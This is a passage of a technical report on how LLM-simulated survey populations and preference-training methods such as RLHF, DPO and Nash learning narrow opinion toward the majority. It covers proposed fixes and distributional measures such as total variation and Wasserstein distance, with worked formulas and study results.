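The study classed a group as highly homogenised if more than 95% of its answers went to one option. On abortion, 40% of the groups in the real survey met this threshold, as did 40% of those simulated by the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but the figure was 80% for both GPT-4 and the largest Llama model. On immigration, 30% of the real groups met it, compared with nearly all of those simulated by GPT-4 and the two larger Llama models. The smallest model produced less homogenised groups.

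That match is less reassuring than it looks because the survey averaged only about 16 respondents per group. A group of one is always unanimous, and any group of 20 or fewer can exceed the 95% threshold only if everyone in it agrees. Many of the real groups probably look united because the survey reached so few of their members. If so, the true share of near-unanimous groups is below 40%, and the gap between people and models is wider than reported. Li and colleagues call the threshold arbitrary and report that the models' answers were more uniform than the survey's across the whole range.

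They also found that the dominant answer could depend on how much detail the profiles contained. When they gave GPT-4 or the largest Llama model only a person's sex, or sex with race and education, the dominant answer on abortion was that a woman should always be able to get one. When they added religion and combined the groups in their real proportions, the dominant answer was that the law should permit abortion only after rape or incest or when the woman's life is in danger. About half of the real respondents chose the permissive answer and 23% chose the restrictive one.

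In a real survey, the total stays the same however an analyst divides the respondents, because it always counts the same people. With simulated citizens, a developer's choice of how many details to include in a profile could reverse a majority-position label. The assembly's census profiles contain seven details and a party, so they are more specific than any that Li and colleagues tested. This experiment does not show that the extra details make the totals more accurate.

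Part of the problem may be that common measures of success reward agreement. Li and colleagues scored each model by the probability that its answer would match that of a random member of the group. If a group splits 55–45, a model that always gives the majority answer matches a random member 55% of the time. A model that reproduces the split exactly matches with probability 0.55² + 0.45², or 50.5%, so it scores lower despite representing the group more accurately. On immigration, weighted by population, GPT-4 scored 0.55, while a perfect copy of the survey's distributions would have scored 0.45.

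Their accuracy-optimisation hypothesis is that training pushes models to maximise this kind of match. The smallest model was usually both the least accurate and the least homogenised, which fits the hypothesis. But the experiment did not examine training, and next-word prediction rewards a model for matching the proportions in its data, so on its own it gives the model no reason to answer with the most common view every time. If the hypothesis is right, the pressure more likely comes from the later training stages that turn a text predictor into a chatbot.

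### Agreement on the same default

Özkan (2026), in *Distribution-First Population Simulation*, gave the simulated citizens more detailed profiles. He based each one on a different respondent from a group of 2,414 Turkish participants in the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. Each profile contained the respondent's demographic details, their actual answers to questions about values, and a short first-person description.

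Özkan compared two ways of estimating how a population would react to a scenario. In one, 40 characters each picked an option without consulting one another, and he counted their choices. In the other, he asked the model for the whole population's distribution over the options and averaged three replies. He repeated the comparison 20 times, using four scenarios.

On average, the most popular option got 69% of the characters' choices, compared with 36% in the stated distributions. Entropy, a measure of how evenly answers are spread, was 0.77 for the characters' choices and 1.46 for the stated distributions, equivalent to about 2.2 and 4.3 equally popular options. The total variation distance between the two methods averaged 0.44, meaning that on average 44% of the population would have to change answers for the two distributions to match. These results came from a Qwen model, and a smaller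 set of runs with GLM-5.2 gave a similar distance.

These numbers don't compare either method with real people. They show that at least one of the two methods is wrong, but Özkan says explicitly that they do not prove the stated distribution is realistic. A lopsided count is sometimes correct. Nearly everyone would rather have $5,000 than a coffee mug, and a realistic assembly should reflect that. In a second experiment with 16 scenarios, the characters agreed most where one answer was the sensible one. But they also agreed on matters of taste. In a scenario about food preferences, 96% of them chose the same option, which is hard to justify as the sensible answer.

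Özkan had the model predict the characters' votes in a past Turkish national election from their values, without telling it their party preferences. The largest party had won 42.6% of the real vote, but it received 88.0% of the simulated vote. Because the same party came first in both, a test against the majority would count the simulation as a complete success, even though it removed most of the other parties' support.

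Özkan attributes this to the survey, which lacked the information that decides votes, such as attachment to a group or a candidate. Supporters of two ideologically different parties could give nearly the same answers about values, so the model could not tell them apart. The assembly's census profiles may have the same weakness. Two people of the same age, job, income and party can want different things for reasons a census doesn't record, and a model given identical profiles will tend to assign both the same vote.

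The profiles do have some influence. When a model booked flights on behalf of 60 characters, it chose the cheapest option for 80% of them, but it chose comfort for 32% of those with high incomes and only 7% of those with middle incomes. This result comes from a single model and a small sample, but it suggests a strong default that a profile can weaken. An assembly with too little dissent would show the same pattern. Özkan cites a much larger study of "digital twins", or simulations of particular people, where the simulated answers varied less than the real ones on 154 of 164 measures.

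### Counting choices or asking for proportions

If simulated people tend to choose the same answers, a developer could ask each of them for probabilities instead. Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in a pilot study in *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-70B profiles from various demographic groups and asked them survey questions that real Americans had answered. In one condition, each simulated person picked one option and the researchers tallied the picks. In the other, each gave a percentage for every option and the researchers averaged the percentages.

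With 30, 50 or 100 simulated people per group, the averaged percentages were consistently closer to the real answers than the tallies were. The tallies often put most of the probability on one option. Across 964 survey questions, many of the available answers received no picks, so the views of people who hold them were missing from the simulated public.

Lee and colleagues suggest that majority voting over single choices causes this narrowing by inflating the dominant preference and suppressing the others. They call this a working hypothesis, and the measurements do not establish it. Their tally recorded the fraction of picks each option received, as the assembly's soft labels do, rather than reducing the shares to a winner. If 30 simulated people all pick A, a count of 30–0 is accurate, so the narrowing must have happened earlier, when each of them picked.

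Greedy decoding could have this effect, since it would turn 30 people who each give A a probability of 0.6 into a 30–0 tally. Lee and colleagues ran their simulations at a temperature of 0, which amounts to greedy decoding, so this may explain part of their result.

Decoding probably does not explain all of the missing disagreement. Li and colleagues found that nearly all the probability was on one answer before any decoding. Özkan varied the temperature from 0.3 to 1.3 and found that the answers remained about half as spread out as those of real respondents. Temperature changes how much one simulated person's answers vary between runs, but the missing variation was between people. Together, the experiments suggest that a chatbot can estimate how opinion is divided better than it can reproduce that division by simulating individuals. When asked for proportions, it draws on what it has learned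 about public opinion, but when asked to choose as a person with a given profile, it tends to give the answer it treats as typical.

Another likely cause, according to Lee and colleagues, is that the pilot study generated each profile from only one demographic attribute, such as being female, which gave the simulated people little reason to differ. The assembly's profiles are much fuller, so its tallies may be less distorted. But the assembly still used single choices, and switching to stated percentages would be easy to try.

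Stated percentages can also misrepresent opinion, by exaggerating disagreement. Özkan compared how widely answers on a scale varied among three families of models and among real respondents, where a ratio of 1 would be correct. The ratio was between 0.40 and 0.56 when the models answered person by person, and between 1.26 and 1.37 when they stated distributions. Stating distributions improved the overall fit by about 7 to 10 points out of 100, but it produced too much disagreement where answering person by person had produced too little. A developer who trained on these distributions would teach the model that people are more divided than they are. Özkan corrected much of the excess by narrowing the distribution without changing its average, which brought the ratio down to 1.11.

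A more basic concern is that the model may be remembering published results. In the election test, the stated distribution was within 0.05 of the official result, closer than the survey respondents' own reports of how they had voted. Özkan attributes this to recall, since the election predates the end of the model's training data. Recall is not a serious problem if a city wants a summary of known opinion, but it doesn't help with questions nobody has polled, and a set of pairs made from 373 outcomes will contain many of those.

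Özkan also checked whether the models reasoned from the details they were given. Changing a relevant detail in the prompt moved the predicted opinion by 1.13 points on a ten-point scale, but changing an irrelevant detail moved it by 1.49 points. So when a simulated citizen's answer changes with the profile, the model is not necessarily reasoning from the relevant details.

### What richer records add

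Some simulations do better, mostly those that began with what real people had said about related questions. The main experiments by Lee and colleagues, which all used stated percentages, varied the source of the profiles and measured the distance between simulated and real answers within demographic groups. The baseline gave the model a single fact about a person, such as "You are male".

Profiles that Claude wrote from people's film reviews or shopping histories rarely beat this baseline. On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the distances were 0.169 for film reviews, 0.163 for shopping and 0.151 for the single-fact baseline. A long description of someone's purchases is apparently of little use for predicting their views on public spending, and it may distract the model.

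The best results came from profiles based on people's answers to the same survey. Lee and colleagues had Claude write profiles from respondents' true demographic details and their answers to 80% of the survey's 60 questions, then tested the profiles on the other 20%. The average distance was 0.134, compared with 0.149 for the baseline. The profiles did better than the baseline in each of three runs with different questions, and the advantage was largest for small demographic groups, whose views a majority is most likely to outweigh.

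The demographic details and the number of survey answers both mattered. Profiles based on the same answers but without the true demographic details had an average distance of 0.163, worse than using the single fact, partly because the researchers had to guess each profile's group and wrong guesses put people's opinions in the wrong group. Profiles with the details but only 20% of the questions had an average distance of 0.154, no better than the baseline. The simulation also tended to be more accurate for a group when the 30 people chosen to represent it resembled the whole group in other respects, such as education and income. This supports drawing profiles from census records, as the assembly did.

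The improvement is modest. It is based on three runs whose results varied by more than the gap between the averages. A distance of 0.134 is also still large for close questions. On a yes-or-no question, it means missing the true share by 13 percentage points, enough to predict 42–58 when the actual vote is 55–45.

Özkan found a similar benefit on Turkish data. Characters built from five of a person's answers about values were about three points out of 100 better at predicting ten other attitudes than demographic details alone. But when he added an invented life story, the fit fell by 10 or 11 points and the answers became even more uniform. Profile length is evidently a poor guide to quality. Real answers gave the model evidence about how one person differs from another, while an invented story led it to answer as a stereotype.

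Lee and colleagues note that earlier researchers also put interviews and other individual records into their prompts, and that collecting these records is expensive and raises privacy problems. Survey-based profiles have the same problems, because someone has to question real people on closely related topics before the simulation is useful.

That suggests a cheaper way to check the assembly than replacing all 159,000 votes. The researchers could put a few hundred of the same pairs to a panel of real people and measure how far its vote shares are from the simulated ones. Neither version of the accuracy score measures this, since both compare a model with an assembly that another model simulated.

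## How preference training amplifies the majority

Preference training can make a model's answers nearly unanimous even if nobody has reduced people's judgments to a majority vote. In this training, which most chatbots go through, people compare pairs of responses and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. Each comparison can enter the data separately, just as individual judgments do when ordinary fine-tuning preserves a 55–45 split. Preference training usually doesn't preserve the split, because the developer turns the comparisons into a score and trains the model to score highly.

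### How RLHF and DPO use comparisons

The best-known method of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer first fine-tunes a pretrained model on examples of good responses. People then compare pairs of responses, and the developer trains a reward model to predict their choices by scoring each response. Finally, the developer trains the fine-tuned model to write responses that score highly, with a penalty if its responses become too different from those it gave before this step.

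The reward model usually takes the Bradley–Terry form, in which the probability that a rater prefers response y to response y′ depends only on the gap between their scores r(y) and r(y′):

P(y over y′) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(y′) − r(y)))

If 55% of raters prefer a response that says "yes" to one that says "no", the best-fitting Bradley-Terry reward model scores the "yes" response higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. That difference matches the split among raters, so any amplification of the majority must happen after the reward model is fitted.

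In the last stage, the developer maximises

average reward − β × KL(trained model, starting model).

The KL divergence is the average, over the trained model's responses, of the logarithm of the ratio of the trained model's probability to the starting model's. It is zero when the two models give every response the same probability. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), the penalty's purposes include keeping responses varied and stopping the model from exploiting flaws in the reward model.

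Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses no separate reward model. For each comparison, let d be how much training has raised the logarithm of the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's. The loss is log(1 + e^(−βd)), so training increases d, and with a smaller β, d must grow more to reduce the loss by the same amount.

### What happens to a 55–45 split

Suppose the only possible responses are "yes" and "no". Let p be the share of raters who prefer "yes", q₀ the starting model's probability of "yes", and q the trained model's. RLHF maximises

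q r(yes) + (1 − q) r(no) − β [ q ln(q/q₀) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀)) ].

Setting the slope with respect to q to zero gives

ln(q/(1 − q)) = ln(q₀/(1 − q₀)) + (r(yes) − r(no))/β.

The reward gap is ln(p/(1 − p)), so

q/(1 − q) = q₀/(1 − q₀) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β).

In Slocum and colleagues' version of this result, the trained probability of a response is proportional to its starting probability times p^(1/β). DPO has the same optimum as RLHF, because its loss is lowest when 1/(1 + e^(−βd)) equals p, which makes d equal to ln(p/(1 − p))/β, the amount that RLHF adds.

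The table shows the trained probability of "yes" when the starting model gives both responses a probability of one half.

| Raters who prefer "yes" | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

According to Slocum and colleagues, developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, dividing by β raises the reward gap for a 55% preference from 0.20 to 2.0. At 0.01, the gap becomes 20, and the model would answer "no" about twice in a billion runs.

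Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case preference collapse. With no penalty (β = 0), the model maximizes its average reward by always giving the highest-scoring response. A 51% majority is then enough to remove the response the other 49% prefer. Xiao and colleagues stress that this would happen even with a perfect reward model, so collecting better comparisons would not prevent it. Replacing the KL divergence with another measure from the same mathematical family would not remove the bias either.

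### Why real training may end up elsewhere

The table assumes that the starting model gives both answers equal probability, and a different starting point can change the result considerably. If the starting model already gives "yes" a probability of 55%, training with β at 1 raises it to 60%, because the lean in the starting model is added to the same lean in the preference data. Training with β at 0.1 raises it to 90%. If the starting model gives "yes" only 10%, training with β at 0.1 raises it to 45%, so the majority's answer is still the less likely one.

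Starting models already favor some opinions over others. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026), a base model with no post-training took the liberal group's position on 82% of political survey questions. A strong penalty would preserve much of such a lean, whatever the raters preferred. Developers who raise β to reduce sharpening therefore tie the model more closely to the opinions it picked up in pretraining.

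Raters also compare whole responses, which differ in clarity, length and tone as well as position. Someone who favours closing the city centre may still prefer a well-written case against it. So p, the share of raters who prefer a response, may not match the share who hold the opinion it expresses. With more than two responses, the formula also holds only if a single set of scores can represent the preferences, which rules out cycles like the tram, library and park. The reward must also be in the units of the Bradley–Terry model. Doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving β.

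Training may also stop before it reaches the optimum. Xiao and colleagues say that, based on public information, OpenAI appears to use early stopping, but that this cannot remove the bias because training still moves the model towards a biased target. Raheja and Pochhi explain that DPO can also miss the optimum because it learns from a fixed set of comparisons, if those comparisons don't cover the responses the model might give.

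Some departures from the formula make sharpening stronger. If only one person judges each pair, every pair looks unanimous, and a model that fits the pairs one by one will move towards certainty on each. Raheja and Pochhi describe DPO as prone to this kind of overfitting. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, report that when several people judge a pair, developers usually reduce their votes to the majority's choice. Reducing the votes to one hard label sharpens the data before preference training adds its own sharpening.

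### Changing the penalty

Xiao and colleagues propose preference matching, which replaces the KL penalty with a term that rewards variety. The term is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives its own response, and its average is the entropy of the responses. With two options, the training objective is highest when ln(q/(1 − q)) equals the reward gap, so q equals p. The starting model does not appear in this formula, so its bias does not affect the result.

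An entropy term is harder to use for text than for a two-way choice, because most strings of words are nonsense and the term also rewards a model for spreading probability over those. Xiao and colleagues therefore use a version that applies only to responses resembling natural language. They fine-tuned two models and measured the KL divergence between each model's responses and the preferences in the reward model. The divergence was 2.23 with standard RLHF and 1.57 with preference matching for Llama-2-7B, and 1.16 and 0.68 for the smaller OPT-1.3B. These reductions of about 30% and 41% leave most of the gap in place. The measure also would not detect errors in how the reward model represents people.

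Soft Preference Learning, a method from Slocum and colleagues, keeps the starting model but controls its influence separately from the entropy bonus. The KL penalty both penalizes responses that are unlikely under the starting model and rewards entropy. A single coefficient, β, scales both terms, so a developer who weakens the starting model's influence also weakens the entropy bonus. Soft Preference Learning keeps β on the first term and gives the second its own coefficient, α. The trained probability is then proportional to the starting probability raised to the power β/α, times p^(1/α).

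When α equals β, this is ordinary RLHF or DPO. When α is 1, training preserves the split among raters, except for the starting model's influence, which is weak when β is small. In the earlier example, where the starting model gave "yes" a probability of 0.10, setting α to 1 and β to 0.1 raises it to about 50%, close to the raters' 55%.

Intermediate values of α still sharpen preferences, but less than ordinary training does. With a starting model that favors neither response and β at 0.1, an α of 0.2 turns a 55% preference into 73%, and an α of 0.4 turns it into 62%. Slocum and colleagues describe the ratio α/β as a global temperature because it flattens the probabilities of whole responses. The usual temperature setting flattens probabilities one token at a time, which often makes odd words more likely in the middle of a sensible sentence. At a temperature of 1.4, their DPO model produced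 stories with many non-words.

To test the method, they fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model on a set of human comparisons, using ratios from 1 to 11. For each of 500 prompts, they sampled 16 responses and measured how much the responses differed. They paired each of three diversity measures with each of three quality measures, and in all nine pairings their method offered a better trade-off than DPO with ordinary temperature.

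Higher ratios increased diversity, but quality began to fall when the ratio was high. The best results came from settings between ordinary DPO and full proportionality, which requires a ratio of 10 when β is 0.1.

On the easier problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions, a model trained with ordinary DPO was right 34% of the time on a single attempt. At a ratio of 1.2, accuracy was 22%, a loss of about a third. According to the formula, that ratio would reduce the sharpened share on a 55–45 question only from 88% to 84%, which is a very small gain in proportionality.

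Variety did help on the hardest GSM8K problems when the model could try 128 times. At a ratio of 1.1, it solved 58% of them, against 49% for DPO, though at 1.2 it solved only 43%. On multiple-choice questions, models trained at higher ratios were about as accurate as the DPO model and less overconfident. That makes sense, because flattening the probabilities doesn't change which option is most likely. Flattening seems to hurt mainly on long answers, where a single unlikely step can spoil the result. A developer might therefore want proportional training on contested questions and ordinary training on arithmetic, but would need a way to tell the two kinds of question apart.

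The evidence on opinions themselves is limited. Slocum and colleagues had their models respond 32 times to each of 60 statements from the Political Compass, an online test of political views, and used another model to rate how strongly each response agreed with the statement. Doubling α relative to β widened the range of agreement, and the responses stayed coherent. The researchers did not compare that range with any population's, so the result does not show that the models express views in the right proportions.

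### When disagreement is a mistake

Some of the loss of quality may come from rater error, which sharpening can remove. Slocum and colleagues offer this explanation for their own results, pointing to the 37% rate of disagreement among their raters. (Xiao and colleagues seem to attribute the same figure to a different dataset, so its origin is unclear.)

The argument justifies some correction, but much less than preference training applies. Suppose a share s of raters really prefer "yes" and every rater gives the wrong answer with probability e. The recorded share is

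p = s(1 − e) + (1 − s)e, so s = (p − e)/(1 − 2e).

If raters make mistakes on 10% of comparisons, a recorded 55% preference for "yes" means that about 56% really prefer it. Training with β at 0.1 produces 88%. For that to be the true figure, raters would have to make mistakes on about 43% of comparisons, close to the 50% expected if they answered at random.

The 37% disagreement rate limits how often raters can slip. Two raters who always want the same thing, and who each slip independently with probability e, disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), which reaches 37% when e is about 0.25. Any real difference of opinion would lower this limit. Even at the limit, a recorded 55–45 split implies a true split of about 60–40.

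This calculation assumes that people make mistakes equally often on every comparison, and the case for sharpening is stronger when they don't. If two mathematical proofs differ by one subtle error, most raters may be guessing, and only 55% may choose the sound proof even though everyone would prefer it if they could see the error. A confident answer is right there. The case for sharpening is much weaker for the car vote, where a resident who depends on driving is not making an error by voting no.

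Sorensen and colleagues want developers to treat variation among raters as information, but developers can't tell from the comparisons alone whether raters hold different preferences or are indifferent and choose arbitrarily. Showing some pairs to the same raters twice would help, because indifferent raters would change their answers more often.

### Using several reward models

Halpern and colleagues keep the penalty unchanged and train several reward models. A set of reward models is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the share of models that prefer one response matches the share of people who do. The models can have different weights in that share. The developer then trains a separate language model on each reward model.

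For the car vote, two reward models would be enough, one with a weight of 0.55 that scores "yes" higher and one with a weight of 0.45 that scores "no" higher. Training a language model on each would sharpen its answer, but this does no harm when each model represents a single viewpoint. If the system picks a language model at random according to the weights, users get "yes" 55% of the time.

Finding a perfectly calibrated set of reward models is computationally hard, even when we know how people split on every pair of responses. But Halpern and colleagues prove that small sets can come close. The number of reward models required grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the average squared gap between the share of people and the share of reward models that prefer one response to the other. Their method adds one reward model at a time, training each on the errors that the existing ones leave.

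They tested sets of up to eight reward models, built from Llama-3-8B, on four datasets with several judgments per pair. In one dataset, the judgments came from models. On held-out prompts, two to four reward models were enough to beat a theoretical baseline that always predicts the majority choice. When judgments on a pair split 55–45, that baseline has a squared error of 0.45², or about 0.20.

The baseline is weak in an important respect, because an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model gives probabilities and can record a 55–45 split exactly. The advantage of a set of reward models should appear later, in the language models' answers, where a single reward model leads to sharpening. Halpern and colleagues did not test this by fine-tuning a language model on each reward model. Instead, they had the reward models rank 100 responses to each of 50 prompts and found that the rankings differed.

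The method also takes more computation and storage, because the developer must fine-tune each additional reward model, then train and store another language model to go with it. It needs data with several judgments of each pair as well. The three datasets with human raters averaged between 3.5 and 7.6 judgments per pair, which gives only a rough idea of how a population would split.

A set of reward models that matches people overall could still contain an extreme one. Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can remove outliers, meaning reward models that disagree with people far more often than the best possible one does, without losing too much calibration. If every question splits 55–45, this would not remove a reward model that always picks the minority's answer, because it disagrees with a random person 55% of the time, not much more than the 45% for one that always picks the majority's.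 A reward model that matches a consistent 10% minority is more likely to be removed. It disagrees with a random person 90% of the time, nine times as often as the majority's, so a developer would remove it if the cutoff were five times the best possible model's rate.

Halpern and colleagues think that, on highly contested or sensitive issues, a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than sampling a viewpoint.

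### Nash learning with only two options

In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) drop the single score. They instead train a preference model to predict the probability that a random person prefers one response to another. They then look for a language model whose responses people would prefer to any rival's at least half the time. This is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each choose a way of responding and the more popular response wins.

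Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium can fit diverse preferences better than a reward model does. Their example has three responses and three equally common types of people, whose combined preferences form a cycle. The equilibrium gives each response a probability of one third. If the numbers of each type are slightly unequal, the probabilities shift slightly, whereas a reward model would put all the probability on one response. Likewise, Nash learning would choose the tram, the library and the park equally often in the three-citizen example.

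With two options there is no cycle, and the minority gets nothing. Suppose 55% of people prefer "yes", the model says "yes" with probability q, and its rival does so with probability q′. The probability that a random person prefers the model's response is

1/2 + 0.05(q − q′).

The model does best when q is 1, whatever the rival does. The 45% minority's preferred response therefore disappears, as it does in preference collapse, and so would that of a 49% minority. The same happens with any number of options if one of them beats each of the others by a majority. In the income-inequality survey, 55% of people put a higher minimum wage first, so it would win every comparison and receive a probability of 1. The three-response example keeps some variety because its preferences form a cycle.

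In practice, Munos and colleagues add a KL penalty of strength τ, which keeps the model near its starting point. The two-option equilibrium then satisfies

ln(q/(1 − q)) = ln(q₀/(1 − q₀)) + (p − 1/2)/τ.

No single value of τ reproduces every split in preferences. If the starting model gives two responses equal probability, training turns a 55% preference into a 62% probability when τ is 0.1 and 99% when it is 0.01. A τ of about 0.25 keeps a 55–45 split almost intact, but it would give a response that everyone prefers a probability of only 88%, leaving 12% for a response that no one prefers.

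Munos and colleagues tested their method on text summaries, with a language model as the judge, and say their aim was to show that it can work in practice. They did not test minority views. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes the training more stable, but it still seeks an equilibrium of the same kind of game, so greater stability alone would not preserve a minority preference between two options.

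### Do trained models still have narrower opinions?

In 2024, Sorensen and colleagues compared language models' answers, before and after alignment, with people's answers to two sets of questions. One set came from international opinion surveys, for which they used the answers of people in Japan, the United States and Germany, and the other came from a personality test. They measured the Jensen–Shannon distance between the models' and people's answer distributions, which is zero when the two are identical. In 23 of 24 comparisons, the aligned model was further from the human answers. For American opinion, the distance rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for the larger Llama 2 model and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma.

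The exception was GPT-3 on the personality test, where the distance fell from 0.60 to 0.44. Sorensen and colleagues urge caution about all the GPT-3 results, because they could not confirm whether the earlier model was a true base model or how OpenAI had trained the later one. All these models are now several generations old.

Newer measurements show a similar effect. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) reports that general post-training (all training after pretraining) removed half of the spread in survey answers and barely improved the accuracy of individual predictions. Western, wealthy populations kept between 70% and 87% of their spread, while Nigeria kept 11%. On one question about whether something was justifiable, an aligned model predicted "never" for all 1,544 respondents, although the average answer in Kenya was 3.44 on a ten-point scale.

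*Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) found that post-trained models did better when asked to state how a population's opinions divide, while base models came closer to producing that diversity in the answers they wrote. This fits the earlier evidence that chatbots estimate proportions better than they imitate individuals. Post-training may narrow the range of opinions in a model's answers while preserving the information it learned about how people disagree.

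The narrowing also occurs in tasks that don't involve opinions. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions on stories that began "Once upon a time". The post-trained models wrote much less varied stories, even when they were told to brainstorm first or asked for several different stories at once. With one exception, larger post-trained models produced less varied output than smaller ones.

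None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the p^(1/β) formula, because post-training includes supervised fine-tuning as well as preference training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) looked at the stages separately in two lines of models, Think and Instruct. The Think models lost their variety during supervised fine-tuning, before DPO began. The Instruct models kept some variety until DPO, which sharply reduced it.

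The paper's proposed explanation is that DPO provides little training signal once a model has narrowed, because the preferred and rejected responses are already much alike. Fixing the preference stage could therefore help the Instruct models considerably, but it would come too late for the Think models. Their developers would need to start by changing the supervised examples, which the paper recommends drawing from several differently trained models instead of one or two.

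## Distributional targets: matching the spread of opinion

A distributional target keeps the division of opinion that majority labels discard and that preference training usually shrinks. Let x be a question, y one of its possible answers and g the reference population. Write P_H(y | x, g) for the share of that population who choose y, and P_M(y | x, g) for the model's probability of answering y. The model meets the target if

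P_M(y | x, g) = P_H(y | x, g)

for every question and every answer.

Wu and Bodhwani use an "approximately equal" sign in this formula because nobody observes P_H directly. Researchers estimate it from a sample, and the estimate also varies with the wording of the question, the order of the options and the date of the survey. If the reference population is a panel of simulated citizens, whose answers are often too uniform, a model that matches the panel perfectly copies that uniformity.

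Sorensen and colleagues call a model that meets the target "well-calibrated" to the population. Calibration usually means that predicted probabilities match how often the predictions come true. For example, when a calibrated weather forecaster gives rain a 70% chance, it rains about 70% of the time. A distributional model's probabilities instead match the share of people who hold each view, whether or not the view is true.

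### Measuring the distance

No model matches a population exactly, so researchers need to measure how far off each one is. One measure is the total variation distance, which on the car vote is the gap between a model's probability of "yes" and 0.55.

| Model | Probability of "yes" | Total variation distance from 55–45 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the vote | 0.55 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.50 | 0.05 |
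| Preference training at β = 0.1, from an even start | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Always gives the majority answer | 1.00 | 0.45 |

Total variation ignores the order of the options, which matters when people answer on a scale. The Wasserstein distance takes order into account. It is the least amount of work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where moving a share of the answers by one step costs that share, moving it by two steps costs twice as much, and so on. On an ordered scale, this equals

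W = Σ |F_H(i) − F_M(i)|,

where F(i) is the total share of answers at point i or earlier on the scale, and the sum runs over all the points.

Suppose the city gives residents four options instead of two, and two models try to predict the answers.

| | Strongly for | Somewhat for | Somewhat against | Strongly against | Total variation | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 | | |
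| Model A | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Model B | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Both models move 20% of the answers out of "strongly for". Model A moves them one step, while model B moves them three, from strong support to firm opposition. The total variation distance is the same for both, but the Wasserstein distance is three times as large for model B.

The two measures agree when there are only two options. With more, the Wasserstein distance can exceed 1, so some researchers divide it by the number of options minus one, which would give 0.07 and 0.20 here. Others publish the formula without this division, so distances from different papers may not be comparable. The Wasserstein distance also treats neighboring options on the scale as equally far apart, and it makes no sense for unordered options such as a higher minimum wage and lower taxes.

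Neither measure can distinguish a model that knows a population's opinions from one that matches them by luck. The coin toss in the first table comes within 0.05 of the city's opinion without using any information about the city. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, found a real case in the World Values Survey. They ranked 66 countries and regions by how well their answers fitted the percentages that one open model stated when it wasn't told which country to represent. Mongolia came second, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians had spread their answers almost evenly over the options, so evenly spread guesses fitted them well.

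*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) scores models against a baseline that gives every option the same probability. The benchmark combines 20 datasets, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas and economic games. A model scores 100 if it matches the distribution of people's answers exactly and 0 if it does only as well as the baseline. For example, if the baseline is off by 0.30 on average, a model that is off by 0.18 scores 40. The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten scored below zero. These models are now old and had not been trained for the task.

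### Training on survey proportions

In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions of Public Opinions*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict the spread of opinion within a group. Their dataset, SubPOP, has 3,229 training questions from the American Trends Panel, a group of US adults whom the Pew Research Center surveys repeatedly. Another 133 questions, used only for testing, come from the General Social Survey. For each training question, the researchers calculated how answers divided within each of 22 groups, such as Southerners, Republicans, Hindus and people with incomes below $30,000, weighting respondents to correct for imbalances in who took part. This produced about 70,000 pairs of a group and a distribution, 6.5 times as many as in earlier datasets.

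Each prompt first identifies the group through a question and answer, such as where in the United States a person lives. It then poses the survey question with lettered options, and the model's probabilities for the letters are its prediction. The training loss is the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's:

KL(P_H, P_M) = Σ P_H(y) ln( P_H(y) / P_M(y) ).

The KL divergence from the human answer distribution to the model's equals the cross-entropy loss with soft labels minus the entropy of the human distribution. Training can't change that entropy, so the two losses have the same gradients. Suh and colleagues also tried the Wasserstein distance as the loss. On questions outside the training data, this gave Wasserstein distances similar to those from training with KL divergence.

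They tested the models on the General Social Survey questions and on OpinionQA, a set of about 500 contentious Pew survey questions that they had kept out of training. The table gives average Wasserstein distances, including those from an extra experiment in which they trained the smaller model only on each group's most popular answer.

| | OpinionQA | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Same probability for every option | 0.178 | 0.208 |
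| Llama-2-7B, prompted only | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Llama-2-7B, trained on the most popular answer | 0.163 | 0.178 |
| Llama-2-7B, trained on the full distribution | 0.106 | 0.121 |
| Llama-3-70B, prompted only | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Llama-3-70B, trained on the full distribution | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Human sampling floor | 0.031 | 0.033 |

The human sampling floor shows how close a prediction could reasonably get. Suh and colleagues resampled the original respondents with replacement and measured how far each new sample's answers were from the original ones. A second survey of the same population would differ by roughly this much, so a model that came closer than the floor would be fitting noise.

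Across the four models they trained, the distance on OpinionQA fell by 32% to 40% compared with the best prompt. They claim a reduction of up to 46%, but their table does not support it. Training removed 47% of the avoidable error (the distance above the floor) for Llama-2-7B and 41% for Llama-3-70B, so more than half of it remained in both models.

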